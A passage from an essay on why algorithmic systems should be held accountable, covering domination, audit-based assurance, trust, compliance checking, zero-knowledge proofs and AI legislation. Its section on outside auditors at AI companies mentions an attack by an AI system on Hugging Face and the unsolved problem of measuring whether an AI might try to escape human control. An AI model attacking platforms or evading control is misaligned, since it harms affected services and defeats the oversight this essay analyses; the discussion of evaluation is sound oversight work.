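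Her position changes if she has nowhere else to go. Suppose each of ten lenders has an independent 30% chance of refusing her. The chance that all ten refuse her is about 1 in 170,000. If all ten instead follow scores bought from the same firm, the chance is 30%. The firm has become Pettit's doorkeeper, and it can change its scoring whenever it likes. She cannot have consented, because consent requires a reasonable alternative. She and other citizens then have a claim to an account from the scoring firm, even if every score is accurate. If the ten lenders decide independently, none of them has that kind of power over her, and a lender would need some other reason to open its model to scrutiny.

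## Assurance and trust

A lender may submit its model to an independent tester because a favourable report wins customers. Governments now give the same reason for testing AI in general, and they call what the tester provides "assurance". Political philosophers use the word differently, to mean confidence that other people are following shared rules. Either kind can be a reason to require someone to give an account.

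### Two meanings of assurance

Accountants define the first kind precisely. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits, a practitioner measures something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for what was measured. At the higher of the standard's two levels, "reasonable" assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to say that the criteria are met. At the lower level, "limited" assurance, the practitioner does less work and says only that nothing has come to light to suggest otherwise.

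Suppose the lender claims that its model wrongly turns away fewer than one in 100 creditworthy applicants. Borrowers learn little from this, because a lender with a bad model would say the same. They learn more if someone with no stake in the result tests the claim, which requires the lender to open its records.

The second kind of assurance comes from John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) describes people who are willing to do their part in a fair arrangement as long as others do theirs, but who cannot see whether the others are complying. Two lenders, for example, might both prefer a market in which nobody buys data about people's private messages. If both refrain, each earns £3 million. A lender that buys the data earns £2 million whatever the other does, and one that refrains while its rival buys earns nothing. If p is the probability that the rival refrains, refraining earns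 £3 million × p on average, so it is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. A lender that thinks its rival is as likely to buy as to refrain will therefore buy the data, although it would prefer that both refrain.

If both lenders have to show an inspector where their data comes from, and the inspector publishes the results, each has the grounds it needs to trust the other. Rawls thought that even a just society needs some enforcement, because citizens with a sense of justice may still suspect one another, and public penalties remove the grounds for suspicion. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office. People are more willing to declare their income honestly, and to pay the taxes that fund the scheme, if they can see that the office applies the rules to everyone. Lazar wants official conduct to be public because he thinks power is otherwise illegitimate, whereas here publicity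 matters because it keeps people cooperating.

### From trust to economic growth

Governments mostly rely on the first kind of assurance. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that measuring and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems will increase confidence in them, and so support adoption and economic growth. Earlier British guidance, *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), speaks of "justified trust", meaning trust that rests on reliable evidence. The argument has four steps:

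1. An independent checker gathers evidence about a system.
2. The evidence gives people justified trust in the system.
3. Because they trust it, more of them use it.
4. Wider use makes firms more productive and improves services.

The first two steps can reduce harm, since the checker may find a fault that the maker then repairs, and a bad report may keep people away from a bad system. The third and fourth steps concern benefits. The roadmap also presents assurance as a valuable industry in its own right. It reports that the British market has 524 companies, worth about £1 billion in 2024, and that this could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI fall.

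The American version put more weight on consequences. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* after receiving more than 1,400 comments. According to the report, disclosures and evaluations lead to accountability only if regulators, courts or customers act on them. The NTIA recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems where needed. The measures that have followed for the most advanced models are voluntary. In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the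 need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended when he spoke at the White House, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The third step is weaker than these documents suggest. In a 2025 survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% said they used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it, so many people evidently use AI without trusting it. The step is more plausible for organisations that buy AI for serious purposes. The trade body techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now require assurance evidence and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. The step doesn't apply to people who need housing benefit, since they cannot apply elsewhere.

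Another problem is that steps three and four work just as well if the trust is unjustified. Suppose a rigorous audit costs the lender £60,000 and brings in 500 new customers, each worth £200 in profit. The lender gains £40,000. If it could buy a seal of approval for £5,000 from a firm that tests nothing, and customers could not tell the difference, it would gain £95,000. Someone who cares only about adoption has no objection to the seal until customers find out. To explain why the trust should be justified, governments need another reason, such as protecting customers from bad loans or being honest with them.

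### Trustworthiness before trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this complaint about public policy in her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), and has repeated it since. She thinks more trust is a foolish aim. The investors who lost their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. We should instead want people to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who are not. An institution can help with the first of these aims only by being competent, honest and reliable, and by giving others evidence to judge whether it is. Trust also depends on the task. In one of O'Neill's examples, someone might trust a schoolteacher to teach children to read but not to drive the school minibus.

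Her point gives a test for any audit. Suppose 200 lenders use scoring models, 100 of them sound and 100 faulty. A rigorous audit passes 95 of the sound models and 10 of the faulty ones, so a borrower who sees a pass can be about 90% confident that the model is sound. A lax audit passes 95 of the sound models and 90 of the faulty ones, so a pass raises the borrower's confidence only from 50% before the audit to 51%. Both audits may look equally reassuring on a website, but only the rigorous one gives the borrower good reason to trust the model.

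O'Neill also argues that accountability can damage the work it measures. British governments in the 1990s set detailed targets for hospitals, schools and the police, and she thought these pulled professionals away from their real work. A benefits office that had to report how many files it closed each week would have a reason to close the difficult ones badly. Applicants would notice and trust the office less. She proposed keeping accountability but in a more "intelligent" form, in which institutions govern themselves within limits and explain their work to independent people with the time and experience to judge it.

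A man who reads his wife's messages every night and never finds anything suspicious does not trust her, however sure he is of her behaviour. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as leaving others the power to harm something we care about while expecting them not to use it. If Baier is right, an audit seems to replace trust rather than create it.

Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance solves part of the puzzle. We rely on bridges and alarm clocks, and we test them without feeling that we have insulted them. Borrowers would benefit from this kind of reliance on a scoring model, and policy documents that promise "trust in AI" may need to promise no more than that. But the distinction doesn't help with the people behind the model, who, unlike a bridge, can betray a borrower.

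For them, a better reply is that checks can have limits. Club members who look at their treasurer's books once a year still trust her in between, and she can show them the books without resentment. A third reply is that a borrower who reads an auditor's report has not checked the lender but trusted the auditor. That is true, but then checking only shifts the need for trust to someone else.

Experiments give the worry some support. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld gave one participant 120 points and let him pass any number of them to a second participant, who received double. The second could first impose a minimum or leave the choice open. When the available minimum was ten points, people passed on 17.5 on average if it was imposed and 23 if it was not. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment several times and found that control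 discouraged people less, usually not enough to outweigh its benefits. A minimum payment is also a cruder device than a yearly inspection. The danger seems real for checks that show people they are under suspicion, but it isn't a strong argument against checks in general.

### Rituals of comfort

Michael Power, an accounting professor, doubted that audits provide much evidence. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), he described how auditing had spread from company accounts to universities, hospitals and environmental policy, though nobody could say exactly what an audit achieved. When a company collapsed soon after a clean audit, people blamed the particular auditor or asked for stricter audits, so failures led to more auditing.

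Power's explanation is that auditors cannot examine everything an organisation does, so they examine its systems of control instead. An auditor at the benefits office might confirm that the office has a written procedure for testing its model, a committee that meets quarterly, and a form that managers sign. She might never check whether any refusal followed the benefit rules. The office learns to produce paperwork that auditors can audit. The process gives everyone some reassurance without telling applicants anything more about the model.

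AI assurance is open to the same criticism. The roadmap reports that UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, is piloting a scheme to accredit organisations that certify companies' AI management systems. Under such a scheme, UKAS checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management system, and the management system is supposed to keep the model working properly. A borrower who relies on the certificate is three steps away from the model. The UK government says that the quality of assurance services is unclear and that auditors often cannot get the information they need from the firms they examine. It also cites research by the World Privacy Forum suggesting that 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

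However, a study in India suggests that audits need not be rituals. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Many auditors reported readings just under the legal limit regardless of actual emissions. For some of the 473 factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The old audits fit Power's description well, but changing who chose and paid the auditors helped to fix them, which his general pessimism would not lead us to expect.

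### Does evidence raise trust in the right places?

Designers of AI systems often say that users need explanations before they will trust a system. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, reports this view along with research showing that explanations can give a false impression that a system is robust or unbiased. Experiments with users tend to support this concern.

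In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a 2025 experiment with 308 participants, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations from language models likewise made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the response included sources they could check the answer against.

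*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. Readers overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length made the answers no better. The gap narrowed when the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's uncertainty. Today's models are far more accurate than those tested, but the error lay in the readers' judgement and would be harder to notice with a model that is seldom wrong.

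Certificates have a similar record. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people, chosen to resemble the national population, and found that a certification label increased trust and willingness to use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. *In Seal We Trust?* (Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference unless participants trusted the institution that issued them. This agrees with the roadmap's claim that people care as much about who carries out the assurance as about how. Neither study could show whether the trust was deserved, because both used hypothetical AI systems.

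Benjamin Edelman investigated that question in a 2011 article by comparing websites that carried a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known provider, with sites that did not. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little to verify its applicants, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. The lender's choice between a rigorous audit and a £5,000 seal has the same structure. Visible signs of scrutiny can therefore raise trust fairly easily, but they help people trust the right systems only if they are hard to obtain for faulty ones.

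### Outside auditors at AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI models are now trying several forms of outside scrutiny. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

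So each company will choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, and may do so before the standards are set. Those standards are internal, so a company could pass by setting them low. The deeper problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies seldom make standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Without criteria, an auditor cannot give assurance in the accountants' sense, but she can give an expert opinion, which may still be very useful.

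Some companies have gone further by letting evaluators work inside their offices. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, which could not have caught problems that arose earlier in development, such as an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It has therefore given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, what it calls employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic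 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe some of the terms, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares the OpenAI terms with METR's terms at Anthropic before and after October 2026.

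| Evaluator | Access | What the company controls | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, earlier terms | An internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review | Published a statement of these rights |
| METR at Anthropic, newer terms | Employee-like | Can redact non-public information, but not veto | Whether redactions affected its findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected tests | Approves staff and access; can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |
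| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months with selected models and records | Can request redaction of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |

The formal power to block a report does not determine how much the public learns. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the earlier terms but made no redactions. Under the newer terms Anthropic has no veto, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list the kinds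 of evidence it had to leave out.

This gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. Anthropic's public report in August 2026 had said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less definite, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models concerned was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. A checker's favourable findings are more informative if it also publishes unwelcome ones, just as passing an audit is more informative if some models fail it.

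Readers still have to trust METR on conclusions whose evidence they cannot see. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks they should not. He points out that METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, that METR itself says some of its staff have strong social ties to such companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors. METR's November findings, published after Gyges wrote, count somewhat against his view that METR could not be a meaningful check, but they do not undermine his point about authority.

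OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's findings unredacted, so OpenAI's own overseers can learn more than the public.

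In accounting terms, these evaluations are closer to limited than to reasonable assurance. Evaluators can report that they saw no sign of a given danger in what the company showed them, and say how much they could not see. Their report is useful to readers who pay attention to those limits, but a headline calling the model "independently assessed" would omit them.

Amodei also had Rawls's kind of assurance in mind, although he did not use the term. In the passage Gyges quotes, he calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying companies' commitments to slow down. Each company may be willing to slow down only if it believes its rivals will. But the details that would best convince a rival, such as how a company trains its models, would also help the rival catch up. An evaluator whom both sides trust could confirm that a company has kept its promise without revealing those details. The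 promise has to be specific enough to check, and evaluators need similar access at every company, because an evaluator who sees everything at one company but only a few selected tests at another cannot offer the first much reassurance about the second.

### A flawless system that nobody can check

In the harmless case, everyone already knows that the benefits office's model is flawless, so this argument gives the office no further reason to account for itself. The argument would apply if the model were flawless but people didn't know it. Nobody would be wrongly refused, but an applicant would have no more reason to accept the office's decision than if the model were faulty, and if she accepted it anyway, she would be right only by luck.

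Harm minimisation also justifies checking the model the first time, since an unchecked model might do harm. But suppose the council has the model inspected in secret every year, and the inspector finds it perfect each time. The council has then done everything needed to prevent wrongful refusals, yet the applicants do not know about the inspections and still have no grounds for relying on the office. If 300 of the 3,000 people it refuses each year pay an adviser £100 each to recheck a correct decision, they waste £30,000. A harm minimiser can count that loss too, and recommend publishing the results to avoid it.

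His reason no longer applies when ignorance does people no harm. Some applicants will accept a refusal without spending money or losing sleep over it, and a borrower who turns down a sound loan because she cannot judge the lender misses a gain but suffers no setback. Assurance still gives the lender a reason to publish an audit, as long as it wants her business. A lender with as many customers as it can handle has no such reason, because this justification depends on someone wanting to be trusted. Applicants to the benefits office, however, have to depend on it whether or not it wants their trust. It seems wrong to make people depend on a decision while withholding the evidence that it is sound, even when it is sound, but this is a claim about what the office owes them rather than what trust will produce.

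On either basis, the office should give its evidence in a usable form to the people who have to rely on it, through a checker they have reason to believe. A published report on the model would do this better than individual letters, which each cover only one case.

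## Governance and compliance

An auditor of the benefits office's model has to measure it against something, usually the benefit rules and the laws on discrimination and data protection. These rules and laws do not work unless somebody checks compliance and enforces them, which suggests another justification for accountability. Anyone who accepts a rule has a reason to accept the records, inspections and penalties that make it effective.

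### Checking compliance with settled rules

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that accountability mainly serves to verify compliance with principles that people have already settled by other means. Lechterman thinks some writers expect too much of accountability when they use "accountable" to mean roughly "morally justifiable", so that accountable AI would be AI with nothing wrong with it. A council can question its benefits manager about whether the model is fair, but it can't learn from his answers which definition of fairness to adopt.

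Accountability therefore works best where standards are clear. After a disaster at a chemical plant, the victims can appeal to pollution limits and the law of negligence. Standards for AI are less settled. Lechterman describes a credit-scoring algorithm whose designers want to widen access to loans. It does so, but still treats some people unfairly. Whether the lender has done wrong depends partly on how much weight we give to intentions, actions and results. Having too many standards is also a problem. A 2019 study counted 84 initiatives to set out ethical principles for AI, and a company can pick the least demanding one.

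More accountability does not necessarily mean more justice. Lechterman points out that officials who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are highly accountable in many respects.

He allows two exceptions to his thesis. First, accountability can expose and discourage egregious wrongdoing even while people disagree about standards. If the office's records showed that its model refused everyone with a foreign surname, the council could act without first choosing a definition of fairness. Second, giving accounts can help people develop standards by revealing problems that nobody had thought to regulate.

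*An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* supports the second exception. It predicts that the profit motive and the wish to avoid liability will make it hard, in the short term, to get companies to consider social effects early. But the documents they produce can inform later policy even if compliance is incomplete. If only 20 of 40 councils recorded how often their models refused part-time workers, legislators could learn a good deal from those 20, though the worst-run councils might be among the other 20.

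### Proof without disclosure

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that publishing a rule is often neither sufficient nor necessary for checking whether an office followed it. Published code does not show that the office ran that code on a particular application, and even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do. According to Lechterman, when Reddit released code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it. Publication can also defeat the purpose of a rule. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023), in *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, note that regulators who disclose their algorithmic tools risk making them easy to circumvent.

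Kroll and colleagues propose that officials prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they decided every case under the same announced rules. The officials must have fixed the rules before knowing whose cases the rules would apply to. Each decision must be reproducible from the rules and the data, and nobody with an interest in the result may control any random choices.

Two tools from cryptography make this possible. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can read the file from the commitment, and the person who made it cannot later swap the file for another. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a fact about the file without revealing its contents. In a standard classroom example, two millionaires use one to find out which of them is richer without either revealing how much money they have.

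The benefits office could use these tools as follows:

1. In January, before anyone applies, the office seals its decision rule and publishes the commitment in a newspaper.
2. When a woman applies in March, the office also seals her data and its decision.
3. It sends her a proof that the January rule, applied to her data, gives that decision.
4. An advice charity's software checks the proof and confirms that her neighbour's decision came from the same sealed rule.
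5. If she appeals, the tribunal can order the office to open all three envelopes, and will know if anyone has changed the contents.

Random choices need extra care. Suppose the office picks 200 of its 10,000 applicants at random for home visits, and the manager wants to harass a particular applicant. She has a 2% chance of selection in each draw, so if he secretly reran the draw until her name came up, he would need about 50 attempts on average, which a computer could run in seconds. To stop him, a rule could require the office to compute the draw from a number it had sealed in advance, combined with numbers that the applicants supply.

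Kroll and colleagues design a scheme of this kind for the lottery that offers 50,000 US immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect the government rigs the lottery, and winners may face reprisals from people who assume they secretly helped American agencies. Programming errors initially produced incorrect results in the 2012 lottery.

None of this shows that the rule is good, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. If the January rule misreads part-time wages, the office can still send all 10,000 applicants a valid proof that it applied the rule consistently. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* separates compliance from openness even further, with a method for proving that government records comply with secret rules. Citizens would know that officials had obeyed the law without knowing what the law was. That might satisfy someone who cared only about compliance, but not someone who thinks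 that power needs a public justification.

### Four goals of accountability

Verification is only part of governance. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, identify four goals that policymakers pursue through accountability:

- **Compliance** commits the benefits office to legal, ethical and technical standards, such as a maximum error rate.
- **Report** means that the office records what it does, so that it can explain and justify its conduct.
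- **Oversight** means that someone, such as the council's auditor, gathers evidence and evaluates that conduct.
- **Enforcement** attaches consequences, such as compensation or an order to withdraw the model.

Policymakers usually emphasise some goals of accountability over others. Novelli and colleagues recommend emphasising compliance to agree on common values, oversight and reporting to build trust, and enforcement to decide who bears the consequences of failure. The right emphasis also depends on timing. A council buying its first model mostly needs standards and checks before launch, whereas one that has just discovered 200 wrongful refusals needs explanations and compensation. Novelli and colleagues also warn against adding too many procedures. For example, an office could write separate reports for three inspectorates and still give its applicants no way to complain.

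This advice is useful for designing an accountability system, but it does not justify having one. The four goals, like Donia's verification and compliance, are closer to methods than to purposes.

### Where rules get their force

Suppose the benefits office has two rules. Caseworkers must confirm an applicant's income with the tax authority before refusing her, and they must keep paper files in blue folders. An inspector could verify compliance with both, but checking the folders would have little value because the folder rule has little value. A justification based on compliance is therefore only as strong as the justification for the rules. The income rule exists to prevent wrongful refusals, so the reason for enforcing it is, indirectly, to prevent harm.

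A borrowed reason can still be useful because inspectors do not have to estimate how much harm each breach might cause. Councillors who disagree about why a rule matters can also vote for the same inspections. For example, one may support the ban on discrimination because discrimination deprives people of jobs, and another because it insults them.

In the harmless case, everyone already knows that the office applies its rules correctly, so there is nothing to verify. A defender of this justification has to show that compliance is valuable in itself, whatever the rules are for.

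Perhaps compliance ensures that officials treat like cases alike. Kroll and colleagues trace procedural regularity to the constitutional principle of due process. They cite an 1894 case in which the Supreme Court found that a woman had received due process because her rights had been measured by "general provisions of law applicable to all those in like condition".

To see whether equal treatment matters apart from harm, suppose an office has 50 identical hardship grants and 80 equally needy applicants. The rules require a lottery, but the manager gives the grants to the 50 people he likes best. Thirty people would have missed out either way, so the total loss is the same. Those 30 each lost a 62.5% chance of a grant, but the other 50 together gained as much as the 30 together lost. The 30 still have a complaint, because the manager had no right to choose by personal preference.

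The principle of treating like cases alike is a good reason to make the office prove that it held a fair draw. It doesn't support much else, since an office that misreads everyone's wages in the same way still satisfies it. The principle doesn't determine which cases are alike. Under a rule based only on income, a single man and a mother of three with the same earnings count as alike, and anyone who objects is objecting to the rule. The complaint about the manager is also partly about respect, because he treated 30 people as if their claims counted for less.

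Alternatively, keeping to the law may matter in itself. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) describes a company that supplies a government with software for important decisions. Its chief executive is a more sensitive social thinker than anyone in the government, and the software follows sounder principles than the government asked for, though officials do not understand it well enough to know this. People are better off as a result, but the paper argues that they no longer govern themselves and live under a benign technocracy.

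Here a check on compliance has a purpose even though the software has made people better off. An auditor who compared the software with the rules that elected representatives chose could discover that a company had replaced those rules. The check is valuable because citizens have a right to make the rules, so the argument from governance does not always rest on harm. It does depend on there being a reason to follow the rule, or to respect the authority of the people who made it. Under the genocidal regime in Lechterman's example, an official who quietly broke the rules would be doing the right thing. And if everyone already knew that the software followed the enacted rules, checking it would still add nothing.

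### Who decides what to measure

In practice, checking compliance with a standard can change the standard, though Lechterman's thesis assumes that people can set the standard first and check compliance afterwards. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) examines the history of impact assessments in other fields and concludes that "impacts" are constructs people create to evaluate a system, and that these can differ from the harms people experience.

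In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues describe the definition of an impact as an ethical choice, shaped by power, that puts some communities' concerns ahead of others'. For example, an impact assessment of a model that decides benefit claims might define the model's impact as the percentage of applicants it wrongly refuses. That would leave out a man who never applied because he could not produce three months of bank statements. If the council then set a target for wrongful refusals, the benefits office could meet it while he went without help.

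This moves accountability further from harm, because the office now answers for a measurement that stands in for the harm. Metcalf and colleagues want assessors to work with affected communities and several kinds of expert to define impacts that are as close as possible to actual harms. At the benefits office, that could mean asking advice charities which people they see giving up before applying.

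Heidelberg doubts that such participation gives the public more control. He once argued for making accountability more democratic by building in room for people to contest decisions, but no longer does. In his view, modern accountability aims to leave the person held to account with nothing to decide. Someone else works out the right procedure in advance, and each failure becomes a reason to refine it. He contrasts this with responsibility, which requires judgement. For example, a parent may have to break her own rules for a child's sake and then explain why. Heidelberg connects accountability with Max Weber's account of bureaucracy, in which bureaucracy becomes more perfect as it eliminates personal feeling from official business.

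Suppose the woman whose boyfriend stays four nights a week wins an appeal against the office's decision to treat them as a couple. The office adds a rule that a partner counts as resident from the fifth night. After the next appeal, it adds a rule for people who work night shifts. Ten years later it has a 300-page manual, its caseworkers decide almost nothing, and the experts who write the manual hold the real power. The public has taken part throughout, but mainly by supplying complaints for the experts to work on.

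Kroll and colleagues notice part of this danger. When a law is vague, programmers have to fill the gaps, and their choices then apply to everybody, although the programmers may know little about the policy and voters can hardly hold them to account. Kroll and colleagues recommend that legislators and agencies specify more in advance, as Heidelberg would expect them to.

Heidelberg's criticism is persuasive when accountability consists only of checking compliance. It is weaker against accountability in Bovens's sense, because a forum can question a rule as well as ask whether officials followed it. A council that learned from the appeal that its rule on couples was cruel could repeal the rule. Heidelberg treats such public argument as a failure of accountability because it shows that the experts have not persuaded the public, but this follows from his view that the purpose of accountability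 is to settle decisions in advance. Leaving decisions to a caseworker is not especially democratic either, and many applicants would rather face a long manual than an official who dislikes them.

*A relationship and not a thing* proposes that the regulator should itself answer to the public. It argues that when companies carry out the assessments a regulator requires, the regulator's aims tend to shift towards the companies' priorities. To counter this, it says, people need access to the documents and the ability to challenge both the company's claims and the regulator's judgement in court. *Taking Algorithms to Courts* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2023) adds that such procedural rights could protect people where courts do not yet recognise algorithmic harms. With these rights, the man without bank statements might challenge the assessment for ignoring people like him, without having to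 prove that the model had cost him money.

Heidelberg could reply that the office would just add a question to its assessment form, and sometimes it would. But if a court could stop the office from using the model until it had done a proper assessment, the public would have some power over the experts as well as a way to send them information.

### What lawmakers give as their aims

Lawmakers rarely rely on a single justification for algorithmic accountability. The GDPR comes closest to a pure governance argument. It makes organisations that control personal data responsible for following its principles and requires them to "be able to demonstrate compliance". Those principles include fairness, accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary, so the duty to demonstrate compliance has several justifications, only some of which concern harm.

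Article 1 of the EU AI Act sets out mixed aims. One is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", which is the argument from assurance. Another is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights "against the harmful effects of AI systems", which is an argument from harm. But the protections also cover democracy and the rule of law, and a threat to those is hard to describe as a loss to any particular person. That concern seems closer to one about illegitimate power, even though the Act uses the language of harm.

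Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had similarly mixed powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It may evaluate a model to check compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for withholding documents or access, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules. A company whose model had harmed nobody could therefore still be fined for refusing to give an account. Lindberg's narrow definition of accountability covers this kind of penalty.

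In the United States, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have required companies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems and the Federal Trade Commission to publish a repository of information about those systems. Novelli and colleagues see the repository as a way to help consumers make informed choices, a goal that need not involve preventing harm.

Newer proposals in Congress put more emphasis on danger. Members had put forward three major ones by early December 2026, none of which is law. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, measures justified mainly as a way to prevent harm. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released such a model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable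 for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have none to check compliance against. The case for their work would have to rest on Lechterman's two exceptions, that they might expose obvious dangers and help legislators write standards later.

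## Whether the justifications reduce to harm and whether they fit together

Lawmakers often cite harm, trust and legitimacy in the same statute without explaining how they are related. They would not need to explain this if every good reason for accountability were really a reason to prevent harm. But if some reasons are independent of harm, a council that accepts several of them has to decide what to do when they support different measures.

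### Counting insults and lost control as harms

The harmless case assumes that the benefits office can withhold an explanation from an applicant without making her worse off, which some authors would deny is possible. According to Diberardino and colleagues, Anna Lauren Hoffmann uses the term "dignitary harm" for an affront to someone's self-respect, which includes both her sense of her own value and her belief that her plans are worth pursuing. An official who refuses an applicant without saying why could damage both, even if the refusal was correct.

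Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, sort the harms from misuse of personal data into seven types. These include bodily injury, lost money, damaged relationships (where lost trust would presumably belong) and "autonomy harms". People suffer an autonomy harm if they cannot prevent future misuse of their data, which is close to what Pettit calls domination. They also suffer one if an organisation does not tell them what they need to know to make a choice or defend themselves. In 2018 an American appeals court accepted that Allied Solutions had harmed a job applicant by not giving her a copy of her background check, since she might have used it to prepare a reply. She could be harmed even if the check was accurate, because an applicant might want to put true facts in a better light. Citron and Solove add that people who never get a court hearing lose something even if they would probably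 have lost the case.

On this view, the flawless office harms everyone it leaves without reasons, so it can be harmless only if it explains its decisions. An earlier draft of the article listed 14 types of harm, and a review on Jotwell acknowledged that some readers might quibble over whether all of them were harms.

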